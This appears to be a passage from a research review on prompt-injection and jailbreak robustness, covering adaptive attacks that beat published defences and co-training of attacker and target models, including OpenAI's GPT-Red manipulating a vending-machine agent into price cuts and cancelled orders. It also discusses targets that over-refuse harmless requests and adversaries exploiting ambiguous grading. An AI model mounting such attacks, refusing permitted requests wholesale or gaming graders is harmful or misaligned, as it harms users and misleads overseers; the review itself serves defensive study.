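Language-model developers have often tested defences on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

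The defences fell into four groups:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- **Training on attacks:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on attacks generated in advance or by weak searches.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
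- **Secret checks:** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test to see whether outside text has taken control of the model.

For eight of the defences, Nasr and colleagues used a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote instructions planted in outside text, based on the results of earlier attempts. The search could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario. The table compares it with a standard fixed attack on two models from 2025. MetaSecAlign is not in the table because it is a trained model. The search succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 5% for the fixed attack.

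| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
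| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack always failed on GPT-5 Mini, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search showed that some did. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 49%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 72% to 54%. Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate to 47% without lowering task completion, but it made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, though they did not test this.

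For the other four defences, they trained an adversary by reinforcement learning against the frozen system, much as Wang and colleagues did in Go. The adversary also read each paper's explanation of its defence. It succeeded in 98% of attempts against RPO, in 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ.

Data Sentinel is the most relevant of the four to co-training, because its developers fine-tuned the detector with a minimax objective, meant to make it hold up against the strongest attack. Nasr and colleagues' adversary had to get past the detector and also make the model do a different task from the one assigned. It failed almost completely at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them. It eventually bypassed the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one.

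Most of the twelve defences never trained against an adversary that kept adapting, so their failure is weak evidence about co-training. Nasr and colleagues argue for co-training, noting that adversarial training in image recognition has given meaningful robustness only when developers optimised the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The automated adversary was therefore comparable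 to a skilled individual, but it missed weaknesses that the larger group found.

### The advantage of moving second

A new adversary has an easier task than a co-trained one, partly because its target is frozen. The target's behaviour is a fixed part of the environment, so what the adversary learns about attacking it keeps working. A co-trained adversary's target is still learning, and may already resist an attack by the time the adversary has developed it.

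The invented game of disguised requests and planted instructions shows how much moving second can be worth. If the target must commit to one guard, its best choice is to guard against disguise, and the adversary then succeeds 50% of the time by planting instructions. If the adversary has to commit first, the target picks the matching guard and the attack succeeds only 10% of the time. For any table of success rates *v*,

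max over attacks (min over defences *v*) ≤ min over defences (max over attacks *v*).

The left side is the adversary's success rate when it moves first, and the right side is its rate when it moves second. If both players can randomize their choices, the two rates are equal, at 34% in this game. An adversary that moves second, knowing the target's strategy, therefore has no advantage against a target at equilibrium. The ring attack's success shows that KataGo was far from equilibrium, despite all its self-play.

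A new adversary also has only one goal, to beat the model, while a co-trained adversary may have several. In Liu and colleagues' self-play, the model that writes the attacks must also learn to resist them and to answer harmless questions properly. Developers may also reward a co-trained adversary for variety or for attacks of the right difficulty. The adversary that beat KataGo needed only one trick that worked, and could be bad at everything else.

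Finally, the new adversary can use all its training on one weakness, while the target has to divide its training among all the situations it might face. Ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's training games because it also had to stay good at ordinary Go. The nine-round target played 18% of its training games against the adversary, and it lost to the original KataGo 66% of the time.

Training a new adversary from random weights also helps if self-play has stalled. Gleave and colleagues note that self-play may settle into a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain by small changes. A co-trained adversary would then stay where it is, whereas a new one may find a strategy far from anything the pair has tried.

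### Access and cost

One objection to these experiments is that real attackers have less access. Few could run a private copy of a commercial language model for months, and its provider might notice repeated attacks and block the account. Wang and colleagues' adversary won only a few percent of its games against programs it had not trained on. But a human learned the ring attack from game records alone, and the participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition saw only how the system behaved. Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker but is not always necessary. On one open model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

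Another objection is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail and not how much an attack would cost. Tseng and colleagues do measure cost. They define a Go program's training-compute robustness as

the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at least a given share of games,

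where the adversary may not use more compute per move than the program. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this figure, since a cheaper attack may exist. For the May 2024 version of KataGo, which had taken about 41,500 GPU-days to train, an adversary that had used 3,671 won 56% of games even against heavy search.

By this standard, some repairs helped. Two adversaries trained against the final nine-round target, without access to its versions from earlier rounds. They won 81% and 91% of games when the target examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it examined 4,096. The original KataGo had lost 97% of games at 4,096 positions. Among language models, the search typically needed 13 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios where it succeeded. That is a 3.5-fold increase, but needing 46 queries would deter few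 attackers.

Repeated repairs did not steadily increase the compute needed to beat KataGo either. Training the original adversary further to beat the May 2023 version took 1,155 GPU-days. Training the resulting adversary to beat the December 2023 version took 1,098, and training it to beat the May 2024 version took 293. The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 positions were 47%, 65% and 75%, respectively. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the May 2024 version was inherently easier to exploit. They think the December adversary learned slowly because of its training schedule and an unlucky choice of attack.

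Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. After KataGo's developer added positions from the December 2023 adversaries to its training, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the two-stone attack's from 91% to zero. Over the nine rounds, training the targets took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computing power, so that a target can train against many more of them. If attacks on language models are similarly demanding to find, a developer who splits computing power equally between the two sides will give the adversary far too little.

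## What happens when language models are trained against their own attackers?

Experiments that co-train language models usually give the attacker and defender about equal training, and some runs finish within a few hours. Most use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The attacker and defender also have less similar jobs than two Go players, who both place stones under the same rules. Writing an attack and resisting one are different skills, and researchers disagree about whether one model should learn both.

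### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a self-play method from Liu and colleagues, the adversary rewrites a request and the target answers it. Each reasons first, and neither sees the other's reasoning. Half of the starting requests skip the adversary and reach the target unchanged, so it also practices on plain requests.

For each exchange, the judge model decides whether the request was harmful and whether the reply was harmful or a refusal, judging each separately. The target gains *h* points for a harmless reply and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *r* points if it was right to refuse or answer, and loses *r* if it was wrong. The adversary gets the same score with the sign reversed.

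| Request | Target's reply | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *r* |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | *h* − *r* |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*h* − *r* |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | *h* + *r* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *r* |

The adversary earns extra points for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Without that incentive, it could turn every request into a harmful one, and the target could then safely refuse them all.

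Because one set of weights receives opposite rewards from the same exchange, Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards separately for each role before every update. They found this critical for a single model to learn both roles.

### What self-play changed

Liu and colleagues also trained an adversary alone, against a fixed target. Judged by text embeddings, the self-play adversary's attacks were 17.8% more diverse. The lone adversary used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play adversary's. In effect, they used 1.9 and 4.6 equally common tactics. (These counts imply that the entropy scores of 0.90 and 2.20 use base-2 logarithms, not natural ones.)

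The adversary trained alone kept succeeding against its fixed target, but partly by straying from the requests it was meant to rewrite. By the end of training, only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept the character of the original.

Target models trained through self-play were safer than those trained on fixed attacks, and they resisted adaptive attacks better than the original models did. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly refines an attack on another, succeeded 22% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 11% against the self-play version. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages, had a smaller drop, from 76% to 66%.

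However, more varied attacks did not clearly make the target safer. The attacks were least varied when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning. The resulting 14-billion-parameter target failed on 31% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 27% for the version with reasoning. But on the precomputed attacks in another benchmark, HarmBench, it failed 3% of the time, compared with 5% for the version with reasoning.

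During self-play, the adversary's success rate fell as the target improved, until nearly 100% of the target's replies were harmless. Benchmark results suggest that this was partly because the adversary had stopped finding weaknesses that the target still had. After training, the four ordinary Qwen and Llama targets in Liu and colleagues' experiments still gave harmful answers to 21% to 54% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, a fixed collection of attacks. The comparison is rough because some of the adversary's attempts start from harmless requests, but the gap is large.

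### When refusing everything is an equilibrium

Under the theorem behind Self-RedTeam, a target at equilibrium answers safely, because it can always refuse and score zero. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that such a target may also be useless. Suppose the adversary sends only requests to which any real answer would be harmful. The target can then do no better than refuse everything and score zero. The adversary cannot gain by switching to other requests, because a target that always refuses never scores below zero, so the pair is at equilibrium.

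An ideal target, which refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well, would also score zero against this adversary. Training could not distinguish the two targets, because the adversary never sends a request on which they would behave differently.

This is a flaw in the theorem's simplified game, where a refusal always scores zero. Self-RedTeam's actual rewards guard against it, because half of the starting requests are harmless and the target loses points for refusing them. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical rule with *h* = 1 and *r* = 0.5. At those values, a target that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always makes the right choice averages 1.5.

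The guard works only if the target can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose it cannot, and a fraction *q* of the requests are harmful. Then

average score for refusing = 1.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + *q*

average score for answering = −1.5*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) = 1.5 − 3*q*,

if every answer to a harmful request is harmful. Refusing is better whenever more than a quarter of the requests are harmful. The adversary therefore has a reason to make both kinds look alike, since this lowers the target's best possible average from 1.5 to 1.

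In experiments with Self-RedTeam, two trained models answered nearly all disguised harmless requests, but a third answered only about half. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 97% after training, down from 99% before. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama model with and without private reasoning, and it answered 94% with reasoning but 53% without it.

Wen and colleagues also object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. A target could give a harmful answer to some request one time in ten, scoring −1 point, and earn 0.2 points the other nine times. Its average would be 0.08, which satisfies the theorem.

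A stricter proposed standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the target to give a best possible reply to every request, including those the adversary never sends. A target that sometimes gives a harmful answer fails this standard, because it would score higher by always giving its best answer. A target that refuses everything also fails if good answers to harmless requests score above zero. But training updates the target only on requests it receives, so training cannot enforce the standard for the rest.

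### Do shared weights weaken the adversary?

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that a model playing both roles is pulled away from strong attacks. If *R* is the target's reward for an exchange, the combined update to the shared weights follows the average of

*R* × (slope of log P(reply given attack) − slope of log P(attack)),

where each slope shows how changing the weights would change that probability. When the target resists an attack, *R* is positive, so the update makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, *R* is negative. The update then makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

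When one model plays both attacker and defender, learning to write effective harmful requests may conflict with learning not to produce harmful text. La Malfa and colleagues predict that training will settle on a compromise that leaves the model weak in both roles. Two separate models would have the same training objectives, but each objective would change different weights.

A toy model with one or two adjustable numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), where *a* is the adversary's skill and *d* is the target's. If the two numbers are separate and start at 0, both sides raise their numbers at the same speed, so the success rate stays at 50%. Once both reach 2, the new adversary beats the old target 88% of the time, and the old adversary beats the new target 12%.

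Now suppose both skills depend on a single number *w*, the model's willingness to write harmful text. A higher *w* makes the model a better attacker and a worse defender (*a* = *w* and *d* = −*w*). The adversary's update raises *w* and the target's update lowers it by the same amount, so neither skill improves. The success rate again stays at 50%, so the training curve would look the same in both cases.

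Real models have billions of weights, and a model that plays both attacker and defender receives different instructions in each role. Those instructions could let it behave very differently in the two roles, but the analysis by La Malfa and colleagues leaves them out. How much the training updates for the two roles conflict depends on how far the roles rely on the same weights.

La Malfa and colleagues also calculate that a small update for the target changes the adversary's expected reward by, to a first approximation, the step size times the inner product of the two roles' gradients. This calculation cannot show that sharing weights makes the adversary a worse attacker, because in a zero-sum game any update that helps the target lowers the adversary's reward, even if the two are separate models. Showing that requires testing the adversary on some other model.

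### Separate adapters on one frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues ran such a test. They froze the original model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. The adapters add at most about 3% to the number of parameters. After training, each adversary attacked the same original Qwen2.5 model with 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. In a second test, each method's adversary attacked the other method's target.

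| Test | Self-RedTeam's adversary | Adversary with its own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 3 billion parameters | 18% | 35% |
| Original model, 7 billion parameters | 9% | 24% |
| Other method's target, 3 billion | 6% | 17% |
| Other method's target, 7 billion | 6% | 18% |

The gaps against the original models are 17 points (with a margin of error of about 12) and 15 points (about 10), so they are unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen. The second test is harder to interpret because the two adversaries faced different targets.

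The two methods also differ in ways other than whether the roles share weights. Self-RedTeam updates the whole model, while the new method updates only adapters and uses a different learning schedule for each role. The new adversaries also wrote longer attacks, averaging 233 tokens (pieces of words) at the smaller model size, compared with 59 for Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues think length and varied wording were key to the attacks' success. Training one adapter to play both roles would have isolated the effect of sharing weights.

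The stronger adversaries also did not reliably produce safer targets. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests that succeeded in tests by La Malfa and colleagues.

| Model size (parameters) | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 95% | 89% | 72% |
| 7 billion | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| 14 billion | 85% | 66% | 71% |

Separate adapters helped a lot at the smallest size but did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam at the other two sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the adversary's success against the original model was more than twice as high, yet its target was no safer on this benchmark. Small adapters may limit how much a target can learn. Some runs also collapsed and produced nonsense, such as endless exclamation marks.

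### Two models whose goals are not opposites

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained the adversary and the target at Meta as entirely separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks must also be unsafe as a target. Their system, AdvGame, also drops the rule that one side's gain is the other's loss. Under that rule, an adversary could win by confusing the target into writing gibberish, which is a bad reply to any request. AdvGame instead rewards the adversary for getting a full answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one.

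The judge in AdvGame compares two attempts and picks the better one. It sees the original request and the replies but not the attacks, so the adversary cannot write attacks that appeal to the judge directly. Comparing attempts also reduces the risk of disengagement, because one failed attack can still rank above another.

Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium when both models are penalised for drifting from their starting points. The target's best reply to an attack does not depend on how often the adversary uses that attack, and the penalty leaves only one best strategy for replying. Once those replies are fixed, the adversary has only one best strategy too. The target in this game does not need to vary its defences to be unpredictable, which removes one cause of cycling. But the proof assumes that the target can choose its reply to each attack independently.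 In a neural network, learning to resist one attack can change the replies to others.

They also tested the finished adversary on three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It had ten tries at each harmful request and needed only one to succeed. They compared it with PAIR, with a related search called TAP, and with GCG, which uses the target's weights to build mostly unreadable attacks.

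| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam's target | AdvGame's own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's adversary | 56% | 41% | 11% |
| PAIR | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| TAP | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| GCG | 62% | 23% | 25% |

Against the model it was trained with, AdvGame's adversary did about as well as the two search methods that produce readable attacks. All three succeeded far less often against this model than against the original, so the target had become more robust in general, not just to the adversary used in training.

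GCG, which produces unreadable attacks, broke the same target more than twice as often as the co-trained adversary. Paulus and colleagues left such attacks out of training because a filter could catch them. Their drift penalty also keeps the adversary writing ordinary language. The co-trained adversary kept up with the readable attacks they tried, but it was at least 14 points short of the best response if unreadable attacks count.

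Training the adversary also made the target harder to break. When Paulus and colleagues taught an adversary only to write in the right format and then kept it fixed, the target trained against it was easier to break.

It is less clear how much the separate models contributed. The version of AdvGame most similar to Self-RedTeam scores each reply instead of comparing two. It cut WildJailbreak failures to 22%, compared with 41% for Self-RedTeam. Switching to comparisons and a matching training method cut them to 9%. Separate models also did not prevent excessive refusals. On Llama, the target answered 70% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99%.

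### Teaching the adversary to attack first

Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model makes a poor adversary because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. So they first trained their adversary on examples that included 8,800 harmful requests in 20 styles, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then alternated between training the adversary and training a separate target, 15 steps at a time.

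To see whether both sides improved, Wen and colleagues matched adversaries and targets from different stages of training against each other, using 320 harmful requests. The adversaries improved early and the targets adapted quickly. Further improvement then became increasingly difficult for the adversaries. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game settling into an equilibrium, but an adversary that had stalled would produce the same pattern.

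Outside attacks cast doubt on the idea that training reached an equilibrium. AutoDAN-Turbo, a search that builds up a library of strategies, succeeded against the finished 7-billion-parameter target 55% of the time, compared with 75% against the original model. TAP succeeded 36% of the time. Some of these successes come from a strict judge, which counted even 13% of undisguised requests as successful attacks. But at a true equilibrium, no attack can do better than the co-trained adversary. That is hard to reconcile with the co-trained adversary struggling to find effective attacks while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more than half the time.

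Wen and colleagues also trained the same target with weaker adversaries or none. The first column of results below covers WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, and the others show how often the target answered harmless requests.

| Training | Attack success | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 99% | 94% |
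| Plain harmful requests, no adversary | 13% | 50% | 100% |
| Adversary taught first, then frozen | 13% | 92% | 81% |
| Adversary not taught first | 8% | 88% | 89% |
| Full method | 20% | 97% | 95% |

The full method had the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions, but its target refused far fewer harmless requests. In AdvGame, by contrast, training the adversary lowered attack success. The fixed adversary there had learned only the right format, while the one here already knew 20 styles of attack. Training the adversary may therefore help less when the alternative is a skilled fixed adversary, at least if the only measure is how well the target resists harmful requests.

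### A head start for the adversary

Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes AdvGRPO, which also trains the adversary alone before co-training begins. Without this step, the target soon dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. To keep the adversary learning, the method rewards it for attacks that are coherent and stay on topic, even if they fail. It normalises each kind of reward separately so that one does not outweigh another.

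After training, the target failed on 21.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests with the head start and 32.1% without it. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 5.4 and 16.9 points respectively. The gap is about the same size as its standard error, so it is only weak evidence that the head start lowers the failure rate. The smaller standard deviation does suggest that the head start makes training more consistent.

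A larger adversary also seemed to help. The same 7-billion-parameter target failed 21% of the time after training against a 14-billion-parameter adversary, and 32% after training against one of its own size. But each setup was run only once. The target trained against the larger adversary also answered fewer disguised harmless requests (89% compared with 96%), so some of the extra safety may have come from refusing more.

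Removing a model's safety training is not enough to make it a good adversary. A Llama model with its refusals removed broke GPT-4.1 about 14% of the time with single messages, while Qwen models that had trained as attackers did so around 70% to 80% of the time.

The trained adversaries still narrowed to a few kinds of attack, mostly requests framed as fiction. The Microsoft researchers tried two remedies while training adversaries against a fixed target. A bonus for less predictable word choice made the attacks slightly more varied but reduced their success rate from 84% to 73%, and a stronger bonus produced incoherent text. The other remedy kept word choice from becoming too predictable, but the same strategy still dominated. Both remedies act on individual words and do not reward new strategies.

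This narrowness also limits how long co-training is useful. The researchers kept the target from when the adversary's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting it too closely to a narrow set of attacks. That target still failed on 24% of a set of human-written jailbreak prompts, compared with 39% for the original model. They think the adversary's lack of variety may be the reason for the remaining failures.

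### Attacks spread over several messages

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extended co-training with separate adapters to attacks that split a harmful goal into harmless-looking questions. Two of its authors, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, also helped create Self-RedTeam. A target that judges each message alone cannot reliably stop these attacks while staying helpful, because the same question may be innocent in one conversation and complete a harmful plan in another. The paper proves that looking back over any fixed number of messages is not enough in general, since the important clue may have come earlier.

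The paper also extends the result about blanket refusal to longer conversations. If a game includes only harmful goals, a target that refuses every message never fails, so refusing everything is part of an equilibrium. The paper proposes first requiring zero failures, then choosing the target among those that is most helpful in the worst case.

The experiments used newer and larger models, with about 16 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates on harmful goals held out from training.

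| Model | Both sides untrained | Trained adversary, original target | Original adversary, trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8% | 17% | 5% |

The adversary and the target both improved on all three models. But each was tested against an untrained opponent, so these results do not show whether the adversary kept pace with its target. The trained targets also refused more harmless requests in most tests. On WildJailbreak, Gemma's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

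### Why the success rate fell

In both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the adversary ended training with a low success rate against its own target, but tests on other models suggest different reasons. AdvGame's adversary could still break other models, so its low success rate came largely from a stronger target. Self-RedTeam's adversary did poorly even against the original 7-billion-parameter model, so the adversary's own weakness probably caused much of the decline.

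The evidence from the other systems is less direct. Wen and colleagues tested adversaries against targets from different stages of the same training run, and tried the finished adversary on other models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the strongest adversary succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it had not trained against. But it had trained only against a fixed target, so this does not show that an adversary keeps this ability through co-training.

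Comparing success rates across papers is a poor way to tell which adversary is strongest, because the tests and judges differ so much. For example, the reported failure rate of Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter target on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests is 41% in tests by Paulus and colleagues, 44% in tests by Wen and colleagues, 49% in the original paper and 73% in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. That range is wider than most of the differences between methods.

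## Does co-training hold up on the largest models?

Most of the co-trained language models described so far are small. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the main test at full scale. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published safety training run. GPT-Red is a separate model from its targets, and OpenAI keeps it in-house because its skills would be useful to real attackers.

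### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In a direct injection, the user tries to override rules set by OpenAI or an app's developer. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red also had some training on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get help with forbidden requests.

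OpenAI made the training scenarios out of tasks it already used to train its models, such as browsing, handling email and writing code. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a target, a goal for the adversary (such as making the target leak a key) and one place where the attack can go.
2. GPT-Red reads the user's latest message and the text it may change, tests drafts of its attack on the target, and submits a final version.
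3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by being too long or in the wrong format. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The target carries on with its task, with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The target gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

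After each draft, GPT-Red can see what the target did, feedback from judge models, and sometimes the probabilities the target gave to each piece of text. Those probabilities could be especially useful when every draft fails, because they may show which came closest. An adversary that sees only success or failure lacks this information, which is how disengagement starts. GPT-Red can also write code that tests many variants of an attack at once.

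Wallace and colleagues used an adversary with no special training to measure the value of drafts. For the same number of queries to the target, revising an attack based on earlier results worked better than making independent attempts, especially when there were many queries.

The pool of targets is meant to keep the attacks varied. In early runs with a single target, the adversary often narrowed to one class of attack. Adding targets that were robust to different kinds of attack gave it an incentive to look for each target's particular weaknesses. In one early run with nine targets, attacks found against one did not always work on the other eight. But those nine targets were frozen, so the result supports using a varied pool and provides little evidence about whether the targets should also learn.

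In the full run, the pool consisted of OpenAI's earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, so it was about as capable as its strongest target. The run also included ordinary training tasks to preserve GPT-Red's general abilities.

### Evidence from the small runs

What OpenAI has published about pace comes from smaller experiments, and it is easy to mistake for evidence about GPT-Red itself.

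| | Small or early runs | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary's starting point** | An internal model trained to be helpful without refusing | GPT-5.5 |
| **Targets** | A smaller GPT-5 model, or nine frozen models in one test | A pool of models up to GPT-5.5 |
| **Tasks** | Mostly direct injections | Direct and indirect injections, attacks using images, and jailbreaks |
| **Published evidence** | Success rates during training, and saved adversaries against saved targets | Tests of the finished adversary |

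In the controlled runs, the adversary's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. Simple attempts to override the rules appeared early in training, and more complex attacks, including text that imitates the target's private reasoning, appeared only later.

The dips are unlikely to have come from cycling, because a checkpoint matrix shows that later adversaries were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved target, old or new. The targets' robustness also rose fairly steadily on tests held out from training. They ended up more robust than targets trained against a frozen adversary, even one that could test and revise its drafts.

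Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the adversary. It improved mainly against the target it trained against, did worse on unfamiliar ones, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. They give no figures for this comparison, but the result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found in much smaller models.

These are the best published signs that a co-trained adversary can keep up with its target, but the adversary started from a larger model, so it may have had more capability than it needed. The Go experiment with nine rounds of attack and repair also produced a matrix that looked like an arms race, yet the final target still lost to new attacks.

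Some of the adversaries' successes were also not real failures by the target. Programs checked many of the results, but the adversaries learned to exploit ambiguous rules so that a reasonable reply counted as a violation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a later version of these tests has better grading to prevent this.

### How strong the finished adversary is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model. OpenAI's blog post *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) reports that in a replica of the contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants.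 The humans may have had a harder task because the contest also required them to keep the user from noticing the attack.

GPT-5.5 took the same test without any training as an adversary. With a single attempt per scenario, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test its drafts on the target, though still not as well as GPT-Red.

A test on ten data-theft scenarios shows more clearly what the training added. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. Both had the same tools and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They progressed equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

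GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had only a description and a simulation of the agent to work from. After practising on the simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Why GPT-Red stopped succeeding

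After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training the next model, GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, which neither model had trained on, and succeeded less than 4% of the time. Either GPT-5.6 had become robust, or GPT-Red had fallen behind and was missing weaknesses that a better adversary would find.

The drop is smaller than it looks, because 84% and 4% are measured in different units. The first figure is a share of scenarios, and GPT-Red could make many queries in each. The second is the number of successes divided by the number of queries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rate for the main version of GPT-5.6, called Sol, as 3.77%. If every query had that chance independently of the others, then

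chance of at least one success in 50 queries = 1 − (1 − 0.0377)⁵⁰ ≈ 85%.

But if GPT-Red succeeded every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest, it would break only about 4% of the scenarios, however many queries it made. The published average fits either case. GPT-Red's success per query still fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

This decline also doesn't show that co-training failed to keep the adversary strong, because GPT-Red had stopped learning while GPT-5.6 was learning from GPT-Red's attacks. A target that trains against a fixed adversary should eventually beat it, as Liu and colleagues saw when they trained targets on fixed attacks. The question is whether GPT-5.6 became robust only to GPT-Red.

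Other tests suggest that GPT-5.6 can also resist attacks it wasn't trained on. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held out some datasets and every coding task from training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. This is good evidence that its learning carries over to new attacks, but GPT-Red's best stored attacks still worked far more often than its average query did. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors.

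GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that Wallace and colleagues replayed from the human contest, apart from one that the grader had marked wrongly. But those attackers had worked against older models and could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

Robustness improved much less against the kinds of attack that the adversary had practiced less. GPT-Red had little practice at jailbreaks or at attacks spread over several messages, and OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol only about as robust as GPT-5.5 against multi-message jailbreaks. One would expect this pattern if training against GPT-Red caused the larger gains elsewhere.

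### What the GPT-6 tests add

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a next-generation target that OpenAI trained with a continuation of the GPT-Red approach and tested with the GPT-Red evaluations it used for GPT-5.6. It also reports results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests in early 2026. A separate OpenAI account compares the two models on jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks.

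| Attacks | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | Queries that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-Red, direct injections | Queries that succeed | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Gray Swan's collection | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks | Requests that the model does not refuse | 41% | 8.5% |

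Astra did better on every row, including attacks that did not come from GPT-Red, so GPT-Red's success fell at least partly because the target was stronger.

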